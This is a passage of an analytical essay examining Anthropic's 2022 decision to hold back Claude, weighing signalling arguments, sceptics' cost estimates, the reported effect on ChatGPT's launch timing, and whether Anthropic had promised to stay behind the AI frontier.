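Anthropic's defenders can argue that the delay, though a poor signal without an audience, would still be good evidence of character. Someone who returns a lost wallet on an empty street is probably honest, because nobody is there to think better of them for it. Similarly, if Anthropic expected no public credit for waiting, the wish for credit cannot explain why it waited.

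The numerical example can include this effect. Suppose that of the 40 per cent of ordinary companies that would delay, 15 percentage points would do so only to look responsible. With nobody watching, those companies launch, and the figure falls to 25 per cent. On average, 17.5 of the 70 ordinary companies then delay, along with the same 24 committed ones, and the observer's estimate of the chance that a company that delays is committed rises from 46 to 58 per cent.

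This reply rescues a fair part of the case, but it depends on Anthropic having expected the decision to stay private. A company can save a creditable story for later, and Anthropic told this one within about six months of the decision, a few days before it had a product to sell. Privacy also made the decision easy to reverse, because Anthropic could have abandoned it in any week of that autumn without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic kept waiting until ChatGPT came out, which counts in its favour, but that launch came soon after the decision, and how long Anthropic would otherwise have waited is unknown.

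### Altman's dispute with Toner

In the autumn of 2023, Altman complained to Toner that the study criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. In an email to colleagues, which The New York Times saw, he called the paper dangerous to the company at a time when the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data. He added that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as academic analysis but told the board that she wished she had phrased things better.

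Altman then talked one-to-one with other directors about replacing Toner. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, relaying a New Yorker article by Charles Duhigg, says the directors compared notes and realised he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. On 17 November, Toner and three other directors fired him. Pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's staff brought him back within five days, and Toner left the board.

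The paper was not the only cause, and probably not the main one. Toner said that the four directors had stopped believing Altman after years of "innocuous-sounding" explanations, although she also said that matters came to a head after the paper (Fortune, May 2024). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the reporter Keach Hagey's book, gives an earlier example from winter 2022, when Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

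When the comparison was published a year after the decision, Altman's reaction showed that at least one rival thought it could do damage, though the dispute is not evidence of why Anthropic waited. Reports on the boardroom fight quoted the passage about Claude, so it reached many people who would never have opened *Core views* or a think-tank study on signalling.

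## The sceptics' case: how much Anthropic really gave up

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had about 50 employees, no customers and plenty of money from a funding round that spring. Such a company could easily keep a chatbot private for practical reasons. It might lack the computers to serve the public or the staff to build a product, or doubt that anyone would pay. A sceptic can accept every fact in Amodei's account and still object to calling the delay a sacrifice, because Anthropic may have given up something that it could not yet have sold and did not know to be valuable.

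### Tom Brown's account

Some of the evidence for this view comes from one of Anthropic's founders. Tom Brown, who had built much of the engineering behind GPT-3's training, talked about 2022 in a 2025 interview with Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches startups. According to the transcript, InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, Anthropic had a version of Claude running in Slack perhaps nine months before ChatGPT, which would be around March 2022. (Retellings that credit a March date to Benjamin Mann may have confused the two founders.)

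Brown said the company was undecided about a launch, was unsure whether the world would benefit, and had not really thought through how it would make a difference. He also gave a reason unrelated to ethics, which was that Anthropic lacked the serving infrastructure (the computers and software that let a model answer many people at once) to cope with a launch. Its doubts about launching had made it hesitate "for too long on building that infrastructure", which Brown now regards as a lesson.

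Sceptics can fairly say that a founder has admitted a launch was impossible. But by Brown's account, the doubts came first and were part of the reason the infrastructure was missing, so the lack of infrastructure can't replace them as the explanation. It does change what Amodei was deciding in late summer. He probably could not have launched Claude to the public the following week, but he could have told his engineers to start preparing, and a launch might have followed some months later, perhaps after ChatGPT's.

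Brown's account is fairly credible because he describes a mistake, while Amodei describes a principled choice. It also gives first-hand support to Singh's unsourced story that staff argued over what a release would do to the world. But Brown did not mention a race. Doubt about whether a launch would be good for the world could reflect fear of a race, concern about faults in the model, or just general unease among people who had joined a research company for its mission.

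One of the interviewers remembered having the Slack version at Y Combinator. It is unclear from the exchange whether this was before ChatGPT. If it was, some well-connected people in the startup business had already tried Claude, and the model was less of a secret than Amodei's story implies.

### Computers, staff and faults

ChatGPT's first weeks are a good guide to what a popular launch would have demanded of Anthropic. A million people signed up within five days and overloaded the servers, according to Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW*, and OpenAI quietly moved some of the load to the supercomputer it used for training. In mid-January OpenAI was still turning users away, and long-term work on GPT-4 had become a lower priority. OpenAI had about 375 employees and Microsoft's help. Anthropic had a fraction of the staff, and Brown had spent the company's first year getting computers for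 training models rather than serving customers.

The running costs would have been less of an obstacle. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that ChatGPT was receiving about five million visits a day, and Altman had put the average cost of a conversation at "single-digit cents". If each visit was one conversation, ChatGPT cost between $50,000 and $450,000 a day to run, or roughly $18 million to $164 million a year. Anthropic had raised $580 million in April 2022, so it could have paid even the higher figure for a while, although the money would have come out of its research budget.

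Anthropic could also have launched on a smaller scale, by limiting the number of users or selling access to a few businesses. Fortune (2023) reported that it released a limited test of Claude in January 2023, within about two months of ChatGPT's launch. A shortage of computers therefore explains why Anthropic did not attempt something like ChatGPT in 2022, but not why it launched nothing.

A small public launch would have been a poor choice for a company worried about a race. Rivals could have learned almost as much about Claude's abilities from a few thousand users as from a few million, while Anthropic would have earned very little. The shortage meant that Anthropic gave up less by waiting, but it did not make a launch any safer. Practical and principled reasons therefore both favoured waiting, which makes them very hard to separate afterwards.

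There is good evidence that Anthropic lacked a product team. Mann has described persuading his colleagues that they needed a product, and Brown said that at the start they did not know whether they would make one "or what the products would look like". But a company chooses whether to hire product staff, just as it chooses whether to build servers. By the summer, Anthropic had a chatbot that worked inside a program millions of office workers already used. Selling it would have required billing, customer support and a good deal of testing, but the basic design existed.

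Claude's faults are harder to assess, because Anthropic has published no test results for the 2022 model. ChatGPT gave biased and incorrect answers, and users soon found ways around its safety features, but it was still a hit. Anthropic could not have counted on the public to be so forgiving. An unreliable chatbot might have embarrassed a young company, which would have been an ordinary reason to keep testing. Amodei later said that Anthropic was unsure of the model's safety, but neither he nor Brown has mentioned embarrassment or poor quality as a reason for waiting.

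### What people expected of a chatbot in 2022

The strongest part of the sceptical case is that even OpenAI's own staff expected little of ChatGPT. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes that "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI had even shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 in favour of tools for particular fields. Jan Leike, John Schulman and Sandhini Agarwal, all then at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that ChatGPT's popularity had surprised them.

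Some OpenAI employees had pointed to Meta's failures, according to the Times. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped, and the company had withdrawn Galactica, another AI project, after three days. BlenderBot is the more relevant example, because Meta released Galactica in mid-November, well after Anthropic had made its decision.

OpenAI's preparations are better evidence than its employees' recollections, which success may have coloured. Its executives gave staff two weeks to get the chatbot ready. Altman introduced it as an "early demo", and the servers could not cope with the first week's demand. OpenAI would have arranged more computing capacity if it had expected one of the fastest-growing software products in memory. If OpenAI did not foresee this success after years of selling access to its models, Anthropic can hardly have been sure of it.

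Still, OpenAI's doubts were mostly about one product. Its employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. They were much more impressed by GPT-4, which the company had planned to release in early 2023 with a few chatbots. Altman wrote on launch day that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal". OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2, had been popular with consumers in the summer of 2022, so by August there was some evidence that the public would take to generative AI.

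The best reply to the sceptics is Perrigo's reporting that Anthropic's staff were in awe of Claude. It carries more weight because the Times observed that daily exposure to advanced AI had desensitised some people at OpenAI. Perrigo also wrote that Amodei knew a release could bring Anthropic "fame and fortune". But Perrigo was writing in 2024, after ChatGPT's success, and being impressed by a model is different from expecting people to pay for it. Brown's interview includes the remark that "we didn't know that it would be a big deal", although it is unclear from the transcript whether Brown or an interviewer said it.

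If Anthropic expected the public to ignore Claude, as sceptics argue, it had less reason to fear that a release would start a race. Conversely, the more confidently Amodei's defenders say he foresaw the race, the more he must have known he was giving up. But a model that amazed engineers at Google might have earned almost nothing from the public, so Anthropic could have feared a race among laboratories while expecting to lose little money by waiting. This seems the most plausible account of what its leaders believed in 2022, and it would mean they acted on a real concern.

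### Putting a price on the delay

Anthropic lost very little in direct sales. OpenAI gave ChatGPT away for its first two months, and the Times called the chatbot a "money pit". OpenAI announced a $20 monthly subscription only in February 2023, about six weeks before Claude's launch. If Anthropic had released a free chatbot in September 2022, the company would probably have lost money on it that autumn.

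Anthropic lost the chance to be the company people thought of first. Within two months ChatGPT had more than 30 million users. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered that figure much more reliable than the widely quoted 100 million, which came from a firm that estimates web traffic. By November 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million users. Amodei was referring to this loss when he said Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI", and he was right to say "probably", because OpenAI was already famous and had a much richer partner. A launch by a little-known company with few servers might have attracted brief attention and then prompted OpenAI to take the market anyway.

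Two investments give a rough sense of the money involved. OpenAI reached a $10 billion deal with Microsoft within about two months of ChatGPT's launch. Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic at the end of 2022 for 10 per cent of the company, according to ForkLog's *Media*, which cites the Financial Times. That price valued Anthropic at about $3 billion. If a successful launch would have doubled its value, the delay cost its shareholders about $3 billion, which is consistent with Perrigo's estimate that the decision probably cost "billions". The doubling is only an assumption, and Perrigo did not explain how he reached his estimate.

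How much Anthropic could have expected to lose by waiting in August 2022 depended on how likely a hit seemed. Suppose that launching first was worth $3 billion if the chatbot became a hit and nothing otherwise. With a 3 per cent chance of a hit, the expected loss would have been $90 million, less than a sixth of the April funding round. With a 40 per cent chance, it would have been $1.2 billion, twice the size of that round. OpenAI's low expectations suggest the smaller sum, while the reported awe at Anthropic suggests something higher.

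If the delay was a costly signal, its strength depends on the loss Anthropic expected at the time. The April funding round left Anthropic with no urgent need for customers, so that loss was much easier to bear than it would have been for a startup with three months' cash.

Anthropic held back by choice mainly in the weeks before ChatGPT's release on 30 November, when nobody knew how valuable a popular chatbot would be. After the release that value was obvious, but Anthropic could no longer prevent the race.

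### What the recovery does and does not change

Anthropic's valuation has since passed that of OpenAI, which released its chatbot first. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Fiegerman's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* (2026), published on 1 June. Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's most recent valuation at $852 billion. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May, up from $4 billion the previous July. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) put its value at about $1.5 trillion when trading began.

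The right way to judge what Anthropic lost by the delay is to compare the company with what it would have become if it had launched in 2022. It could have grown a great deal since then and still have lost something by waiting. An earlier launch might have made Anthropic richer still, or it might have tied the company to a consumer business that lost money for years.

Anthropic's recovery also owed a great deal to a success it had not foreseen. Brown said it was not clear that the company would succeed until Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that programmers liked, and that the model's reception had surprised the company. One of his interviewers recalled that the startups Y Combinator funds had mostly chosen OpenAI throughout 2023. Anthropic's share among them was below 10 per cent before it rose to between 20 and 30 per cent in 2024. So the company spent well over a year in a weak position,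 with no assurance that it would recover, and Amodei could not have counted in 2022 on a success in coding two years later.

Anthropic's later success may even have made the delay more expensive for its founders and early staff. Anthropic sold Google a tenth of its shares for $300 million. At twice the valuation, the same money would have bought only a twentieth. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, the other twentieth would be worth $75 billion, though the stake would have shrunk considerably because Anthropic has issued many shares since 2022. The founders and staff gave up some of that value only if the delay lowered the price Google paid, and it may not have.

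Sceptics can draw a more limited conclusion from the recovery, that Anthropic did not need to be first with consumers because it grew by selling to businesses and programmers. Amodei's phrase "very commercially expensive" is true of the consumer market, but it is much less certain that it applies to the company as a whole.

### FTX, Google and the 2023 release

Sceptics also question why Anthropic stopped waiting. The company said in March 2023 that the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed, and Amodei later said that the race had already begun. Sceptics suggest that Anthropic simply needed money because its biggest backer had gone bankrupt, and the timing makes this worth considering.

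| Date | Money | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Bankman-Fried leads a $580 million round | Staff are already using Claude in Slack, if Brown's dating is right |
| Late summer 2022 | – | Anthropic decides against a release |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX collapses | – |
| 30 November 2022 | – | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| Late 2022, exact date unknown | Google invests about $300 million | – |
| January 2023 | – | Anthropic begins a limited test of Claude |
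| February 2023 | The press reports Google's investment and a partnership with Google Cloud | – |
| 14 March 2023 | – | Anthropic launches Claude |
| After the launch | Anthropic raises $450 million | – |

Anthropic had plenty of money when it decided not to release Claude, and it began testing the model with outsiders about two months after FTX failed. Investors usually find it easier to back a company with a product on sale, and Anthropic raised its $450 million round after the launch. When it announced the round, it named Claude as part of the work the money would support. The company also needed far more capital than it had to keep up. Amodei predicted in 2024 that training a single frontier model would soon cost about $1 billion.

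But FTX's collapse did not leave Anthropic short of cash. Bankman-Fried's firm had already invested its $500 million in exchange for shares. FTX's creditors took over those shares and sold most of them in 2024, while Anthropic kept the money. Google then invested another $300 million before Claude was on sale, so Anthropic could evidently attract a large investor without a public product. With those sums and a small staff, it was unlikely to run out of money in early 2023, though it had lost a very generous backer for future rounds. Growth is therefore a more plausible financial motive than survival.

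The order of events cannot show how much that motive mattered, because FTX failed shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and almost anything Anthropic did in response to either came after both. Google's cloud division also agreed to supply chips both to train and to run Claude, which would have eased the shortage Brown described. Between November and March, the gap between Claude and public models shrank, the race began, Anthropic lost its main backer, and its access to computers improved. Each change made a launch more attractive, and several probably mattered.

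ChatGPT's arrival was the largest change, and it would have been reason enough to launch even if FTX had stayed solvent. It is less clear that FTX's collapse alone would have been enough, since Google was willing to invest in a company with nothing on sale. Anthropic's cash balance in November 2022 and its internal papers from the following weeks would be much better evidence than the dates of these events.

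## Whether holding Claude back slowed the race

Anthropic meant its delay to give the whole industry more time, so the value of the delay depends on why OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did. In June 2026 the news agency Reuters reported that OpenAI did so because it had heard about Claude, which is awkward for Anthropic.

### Two weeks in November

Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), republished in full by Inside Retail, cites four people familiar with the matter. They said some OpenAI employees had been building a "super-assistant" on the company's most advanced models, and officials at one point considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman was working separately on a chat interface. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One of the four recalled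 the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

In February 2023, the New York Times had described the same two weeks in an article that also ran in Khaleej Times as *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. An OpenAI executive told employees to release a free chatbot called "Chat with GPT-3.5" in two weeks. ChatGPT came out thirteen days later, so the order came on about 17 November 2022. It confused some staff, who had worked all year towards GPT-4. Three people told the Times that staff had expected to release GPT-4 in early 2023 with a few chatbots. According to the paper's sources, some executives worried that rivals, whom the Times did not name, would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. The executives also reasoned that releasing an older model quickly would bring in feedback for improving the new one.

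In a February 2023 passage that Willison quotes, Forbes explained the change of plan without mentioning Anthropic. OpenAI had shelved its chatbot in favour of specialised tools, but these failed to catch on inside the company. Meanwhile, Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, had helped set off a boom in AI products. OpenAI then went back to the chatbot.

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, described a more deliberate process in a CNBC interview relayed by OODA Loop. By that account, the executive team spent an entire meeting some weeks before the launch debating whether to release ChatGPT. Computing capacity was short, and OpenAI saw itself mainly as a supplier to developers and businesses. Altman favoured "just trying it". If the meeting took place before mid-November, OpenAI was already discussing a release when the rumours arrived.

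These accounts are fairly easy to reconcile. Altman's enthusiasm, the wish for feedback and the failure of the other tools explain why OpenAI wanted to release a chatbot, but only the fear that a competitor was about to go first explains the two-week deadline. The rumour therefore probably affected the date more than the decision to launch, although the company might have dropped the idea again without it.

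### How many witnesses there are

*Inside the chaos at OpenAI* (Hao and Warzel, 2023), an article in The Atlantic, drew on ten interviews with current and former OpenAI staff. It reported that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI before ChatGPT launched. Karen Hao returned to the subject in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, so the book and the article should not count as separate investigations.

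| Account | Sources | Reason for launching in November | Names Anthropic as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, February 2023 | Three unnamed people for the original schedule | Fear that rivals would go first, wish for feedback | No |
| Forbes, February 2023 | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and possibly others | Other tools had failed, AI products were booming | No |
| Hao and Warzel, November 2023 | Ten interviews for the whole article | Rumours about Anthropic | Yes |
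| Reuters, June 2026 | Four unnamed people | Rumours about Anthropic | Yes |

These sources should not be treated as independent confirmation of one another, because only a few OpenAI employees would have known why the executives changed their minds, and the same person may have talked to several reporters. Those who spoke to Reuters were recalling events from more than three years earlier, after other journalists had published the story. The Times's account deserves extra weight because it appeared less than three months after the launch. It supports the claim that OpenAI feared being beaten to a release, but not the claim that it feared Anthropic in particular.

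Executives who spoke on the record had a reason to leave Anthropic out, since few companies like to say that a smaller competitor pressured them into acting. Former employees unhappy with Altman may have had a reason to emphasise Anthropic's role. The rumours probably existed and probably hurried the launch, but it is much less certain how much they mattered compared with the other reasons.

None of these accounts specifies the content of the rumour. Anthropic had published a paper on training chat assistants in April 2022, so OpenAI did not need a rumour to know about that work. The news in November must have been something more, perhaps that Claude was unusually good or close to launch. A rumour that Claude was close to launch may have been wrong, because Anthropic says it was still holding the model back.

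### Testimony about the launch

Former OpenAI directors have since testified about ChatGPT's release in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sought to prove that the company had abandoned its non-profit mission. Shivon Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Toner said in a video deposition that the board had learned of the launch through social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*.

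Witnesses can be punished for lying under oath, so this evidence is firmer than anonymous interviews. But it concerns who knew about the launch and doesn't show why OpenAI chose November. A company might well fail to tell its directors because it was rushing to meet a two-week deadline, or because it thought the launch too minor to mention. Toner added that she was used to the board not being informed about things.

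A message among the lawsuit's documents is more suggestive. In it, Mira Murati, who became OpenAI's technology chief, discusses whether to give away a model for anyone to use and modify, according to techyes, a website that copied The Verge's digest of the documents. Murati supported the idea in general. But OpenAI had heard that Stability was about to do something similar, and she wrote that getting the model out "in a couple of weeks at any cost" for that reason was "not in line at all with my motivations".

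Although that exchange was not about ChatGPT, it suggests that OpenAI might have rushed out a release on news of a competitor's plans, and that at least one senior person there disliked the idea. This makes the Reuters account easier to believe, but it also weakens the idea that Claude was necessary for the outcome, since a rumour about another company might have had the same effect a few weeks later. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the trial did not settle the matter because the case did not depend on the date of ChatGPT's launch.

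### A secret that partly leaked

If the Reuters account is right, OpenAI knew that Anthropic had a chatbot but did not know that Anthropic had chosen to keep it private. That would have undermined Anthropic's attempt to prevent a race, because OpenAI would reasonably have assumed that a rival with a working chatbot intended to launch it.

Claude was unlikely to stay secret for long. Many of Anthropic's staff had friends at OpenAI, both companies were in San Francisco, and people at Y Combinator may already have tried the Slack version. Nobody has shown how the information spread, but an ordinary conversation between former colleagues would have been enough.

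The suspicion predates the Reuters report. In an online discussion of *Core views*, one commenter asked whether Claude's capabilities had leaked to OpenAI employees. The commenter's best guess, given only about a 30 per cent chance, was that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in large part because someone saw or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude. The comment offered no evidence that such a demonstration took place.

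Later reporting fits only part of that guess. OpenAI already had a chat interface and an assistant project before the November rumours, so Claude probably did not give the company the idea for a chatbot. The claim that news of Claude hastened the release has much better support. Anthropic would bear less responsibility for hastening a product by a few months than for inspiring it.

The rumour also complicates the contrast that Imbrie, Daniels and Toner drew between Anthropic's patience and OpenAI's launch. If OpenAI hurried because of Claude, the two decisions were connected, and Anthropic had helped create the pressure it hoped to avoid. OpenAI was still responsible for its own launch and could have waited despite the rumour.

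### Three other ways 2022 could have gone

No one can check what would have happened if Anthropic had released Claude before ChatGPT, but the dates allow rough estimates of when a chatbot would have reached a mass audience.

If Anthropic had released Claude between the end of August and the middle of September, when it apparently decided against doing so, the launch would have been small because it lacked the computers to serve millions of people. OpenAI would have faced an actual product instead of a rumour. In November OpenAI took thirteen days to respond, but in September it might have needed longer to finish its chatbot and decide that Claude was a serious threat. If it had taken four to eight weeks, ChatGPT would have appeared between 28 September and 10 November, about three to nine weeks earlier than it did.

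If Claude had been an immediate hit, the mass-market chatbot would have arrived eleven to thirteen weeks earlier than it did. But a small launch by an unfamiliar company might have attracted as little interest as Meta's BlenderBot, and might have reassured OpenAI. Anthropic might also have needed until December to prepare, in which case ChatGPT's release date might not have changed. Amodei's claim that the delay gave the world "a few months" is therefore possible but near the top of the range, and a few weeks is a better central estimate.

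If Anthropic had withheld Claude without anyone at OpenAI hearing about it, OpenAI would probably have kept to its earlier plan to launch a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. That would mean the rumour brought the launch forward to 30 November 2022 by three to four months, depending on the planned date in March. GPT-4 came out on 14 March, 104 days after ChatGPT. It might have been ready a little sooner if ChatGPT's unexpected popularity had not drawn people and computers away from it.

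That estimate assumes that nothing else would have made OpenAI hurry. Reuters wrote that officials had considered the March date "at one point", which is weaker than saying they had committed to it. If we guess that, without the rumour, there was a 70 per cent chance of OpenAI keeping to March and a 30 per cent chance of it launching in November anyway, then the rumour hastened the launch by an average of 0.7 × 104 days, or about 73 days. That is a little over ten weeks, compared with the three to nine weeks that withholding Claude probably gained.

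If Anthropic had never built Claude, the first chatbot launch would have come at about the same time. There would have been no rumour, and OpenAI would probably have launched in March 2023. The competition afterwards might have been less intense, because each company would have had one fewer reason to hurry. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, a company that compares AI models, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet on OpenAI following soon, and vice versa. Amodei moved researchers to "reasoning" models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's success with them, and OpenAI later put more resources into its coding product after Anthropic pulled ahead there. But Google and others would still have been competing with OpenAI, and the field would have lost whatever Anthropic learned about safety by working on Claude.

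| Scenario | First mass-market chatbot | Most likely company | Change from the actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude withheld, but rumours spread (what happened) | 30 November 2022 | OpenAI | – |
| Claude released in late summer 2022 | Late September to mid-November 2022 | OpenAI, though Claude itself could have been the hit | About 3 to 9 weeks earlier |
| Claude withheld and kept secret | March 2023 | OpenAI | 3 to 4 months later |
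| Claude never built | March 2023 | OpenAI | 3 to 4 months later |

Another participant in the discussion of *Core views* had ranked a company's options by how much they speed up AI, from least to most: building nothing, building something in complete secrecy, building something that competitors learn about, generating hype with demonstrations, and releasing a product. The estimated dates broadly match that order, except that building nothing and keeping Claude secret tie. Anthropic aimed for secrecy, but competitors learned about Claude.

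### How far Anthropic can be blamed for the leak

Anthropic's leaders could not have known in August 2022 that Altman would hear about Claude in November and respond within two weeks. They had already built the model, so they could only choose between releasing it and holding it back. Given the dates above, holding it back was the better choice for anyone who wanted to avoid a race, because a release would have revealed much more about Claude to OpenAI than the leak did, and sooner.

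This is a good defence of the decision not to release Claude, but it does not address the decision to build it. Founders who had worked at OpenAI had every reason to expect news to travel between the two firms. They could therefore have foreseen that a private model might put pressure on rivals, even if they could not have predicted when. Anthropic's answer is that safety research needs advanced models, which may be right. If so, Anthropic should count the pressure on rivals as a harm of that research.

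Anthropic could perhaps have told OpenAI privately that it had no launch planned, though there is no sign in the published accounts that anyone tried this. It might have helped if both companies were willing to wait, but Anthropic's founders did not trust OpenAI's leaders, and Altman had little reason to take the founders' word. An agreement between competitors to keep products off the market could also have caused trouble under competition law.

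The hurry may also have affected safety less than the two-week deadline suggests. OpenAI's customers were already using the model underlying ChatGPT, so it was not entirely untested. The launch does sound careless, because the Atlantic passage that Willison (2023) quotes describes it as so quiet that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened. The greater danger came afterwards, when ChatGPT's success made other companies hurry too.

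### What a few months were worth

A delay helps only if people use the time. In the autumn of 2022, Anthropic continued its safety research, including its work on Constitutional AI, while OpenAI spent months testing and adjusting GPT-4. A few more weeks of this work may have made both companies' models somewhat safer. Almost nobody else could have benefited, because governments, schools and outside researchers did not know they had extra time.

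The delay was very unlikely to prevent the race. OpenAI already intended to release chatbots with GPT-4, and Google had comparable technology. After ChatGPT's success, Google declared a "code red" and sped up many of its AI products, and by February 2023 the Chinese company Baidu was preparing to release a chatbot in March. If the first hit chatbot had instead launched in March 2023, companies would presumably have responded in much the same way that spring. Anthropic's choice could affect when the race started, and perhaps how well prepared the first companies were, but probably not whether others joined.

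Some people would say an earlier start was good because ChatGPT made governments pay attention to AI, and there is decent evidence that it did. About two months after the launch, Altman flew to Washington to explain the chatbot to lawmakers. The Times reported that he feared too much hype would provoke a regulatory backlash. In December 2022 he had asked Brockman to delete a tweet announcing two million users. Within a year of the launch, Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test advanced models.

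If this argument is right, Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the public's first encounter with a popular chatbot. An earlier encounter would have come while the technology was weaker, which would have been useful because governments would have had longer to prepare for stronger systems. OpenAI's March plan would have given governments less warning, since many people would have first encountered a chatbot with GPT-4. By the same reasoning, the leak that spoiled Anthropic's plan did some good.

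But the launch that alarmed governments also attracted money and competitors, and companies reacted much faster. Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI and Google's code red both came within about two months, while the British summit came after eleven. An early warning helps only if governments gain more from it than developers gain from the extra investment, and nobody has measured either. Both effects are also limited, because if OpenAI had kept to March, politicians would probably have begun to worry in the spring of 2023 instead of the winter, and investors would also have arrived a few months later.

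## Whether Anthropic had promised to stay behind the frontier, 2023 to 2025

If Anthropic kept Claude private in 2022 on principle, the principle might have applied to later models too. Many people who followed the company believed it had promised to build powerful models for research without ever putting the best model on the market. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised it as a leader in its field, which started an argument that was still going at the end of 2025.

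### What the "gap" sentence could mean

Anthropic published little to support the belief that it had promised to stay behind the frontier. *Core views* said that Anthropic had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller. This could be read as a rule that Anthropic will not release a model that moves the public frontier, and will wait for another company to catch up first. A weaker reading is that Anthropic considers case by case what a launch would reveal, and in March 2023 thought that launching Claude would reveal little. The surrounding text favours the weaker reading, because it says only that Anthropic aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, which does not rule out doing so.

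Taken literally, the sentence also suggests that the gap had narrowed but not closed, and that Claude was still somewhat ahead of any public model in early March 2023. OpenAI then launched GPT-4 on the same day as Claude, so Claude was behind the public frontier from the first day of its general release.

*Core views* says that Anthropic planned to promise, in a form outsiders could check, to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. Anthropic also planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. Unlike a promise to stay behind the frontier, neither plan depended on what rivals had released.

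Amodei's public remarks went a little further. On a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI, he said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organisations were building. He thought safety work should use models "reasonably close to state of the art". Critics have dated the interview to March 2023, but it may be a year older, which would put it before the decision on Claude. Later in 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had been relatively responsible because "we didn't cause the big acceleration" that followed ChatGPT. He said that once the ecosystem had changed, Anthropic "did a lot of things to stay on the frontier".

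The second remark resembles the race explanation that Amodei gave Perrigo in 2024, so he was already connecting Anthropic's restraint with the race by 2023. He did not promise in either interview to stay behind the frontier. His words were "close to" the frontier and "on" it, though a listener who hoped for restraint could have heard a promise in either interview.

### The investor pitch and the first RSP

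Anthropic was meanwhile telling investors about a much more ambitious plan. In a leaked 2023 pitch deck, it sought about a billion dollars to build a model far stronger than any then on sale, and predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Critics took this as clear evidence that Anthropic meant to win the AI race.

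Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that the pitch could be consistent with a promise to stay behind the frontier in public. In Gwern's example, two companies have the best models, and each keeps improvements in reserve. A newcomer spends $10 billion to match the models they sell. The two companies respond by cutting prices or releasing what they had held back, and the newcomer, now in third place, goes bankrupt. Other companies see the danger and don't try. Anthropic could then be impossible to catch while selling only the second-best model.

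Others found it hard to believe that investors would put billions into a company that had promised never to outdo its main competitor. Gwern replied that investors had accepted odder terms from OpenAI, which advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The deck also doesn't rule out Gwern's view, since it describes training the best models rather than releasing them. Even so, the simpler reading is that Anthropic wanted to have the best models and sell them.

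The RSP followed in September 2023. Its tiers of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), depend on how much harm a model could do. Anthropic excluded rivals' models from this calculation, with the stated aim of avoiding a "race to the bottom". According to the passage quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a discussion on LessWrong (an online forum where many AI safety researchers write), a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in Anthropic's.

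The policy was therefore stricter than a "gap" rule in some situations and looser in others.

| Model Anthropic wants to release | Under a "gap" rule | Under the 2023 RSP |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead of public models, with adequate safeguards | Wait | Release |
| Ahead of public models, without adequate safeguards | Wait | Wait |
| No better than public models, with adequate safeguards | Release | Release |
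| No better than public models, without adequate safeguards | Release | Wait |

A company could follow both rules at once by releasing a model only if it was safe enough and did not move the frontier. Anthropic did not say whether the RSP replaced its earlier caution or added to it. Some readers assumed the company would still stay at or behind the frontier and would now also be careful. The two rules give different results in the first and last rows, and Anthropic's next major release tested the case in the first row.

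### Was Claude 3 ahead?

Anthropic's models stayed behind the frontier for the first year. Claude 2, released in July 2023, could take in more text at once than its rivals but was otherwise much weaker than GPT-4. That is consistent with a promise to stay behind, but also with a small company not yet being able to build anything better, so that year's releases cannot show whether Anthropic was holding back.

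Opus was the largest of the three Claude 3 models. Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in *Anthropic AI made the right call*, said Opus outperformed its peers on most common tests and described it as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Anthropic also argued for being at the frontier, on the hypothesis that a company there could best steer AI towards good outcomes.

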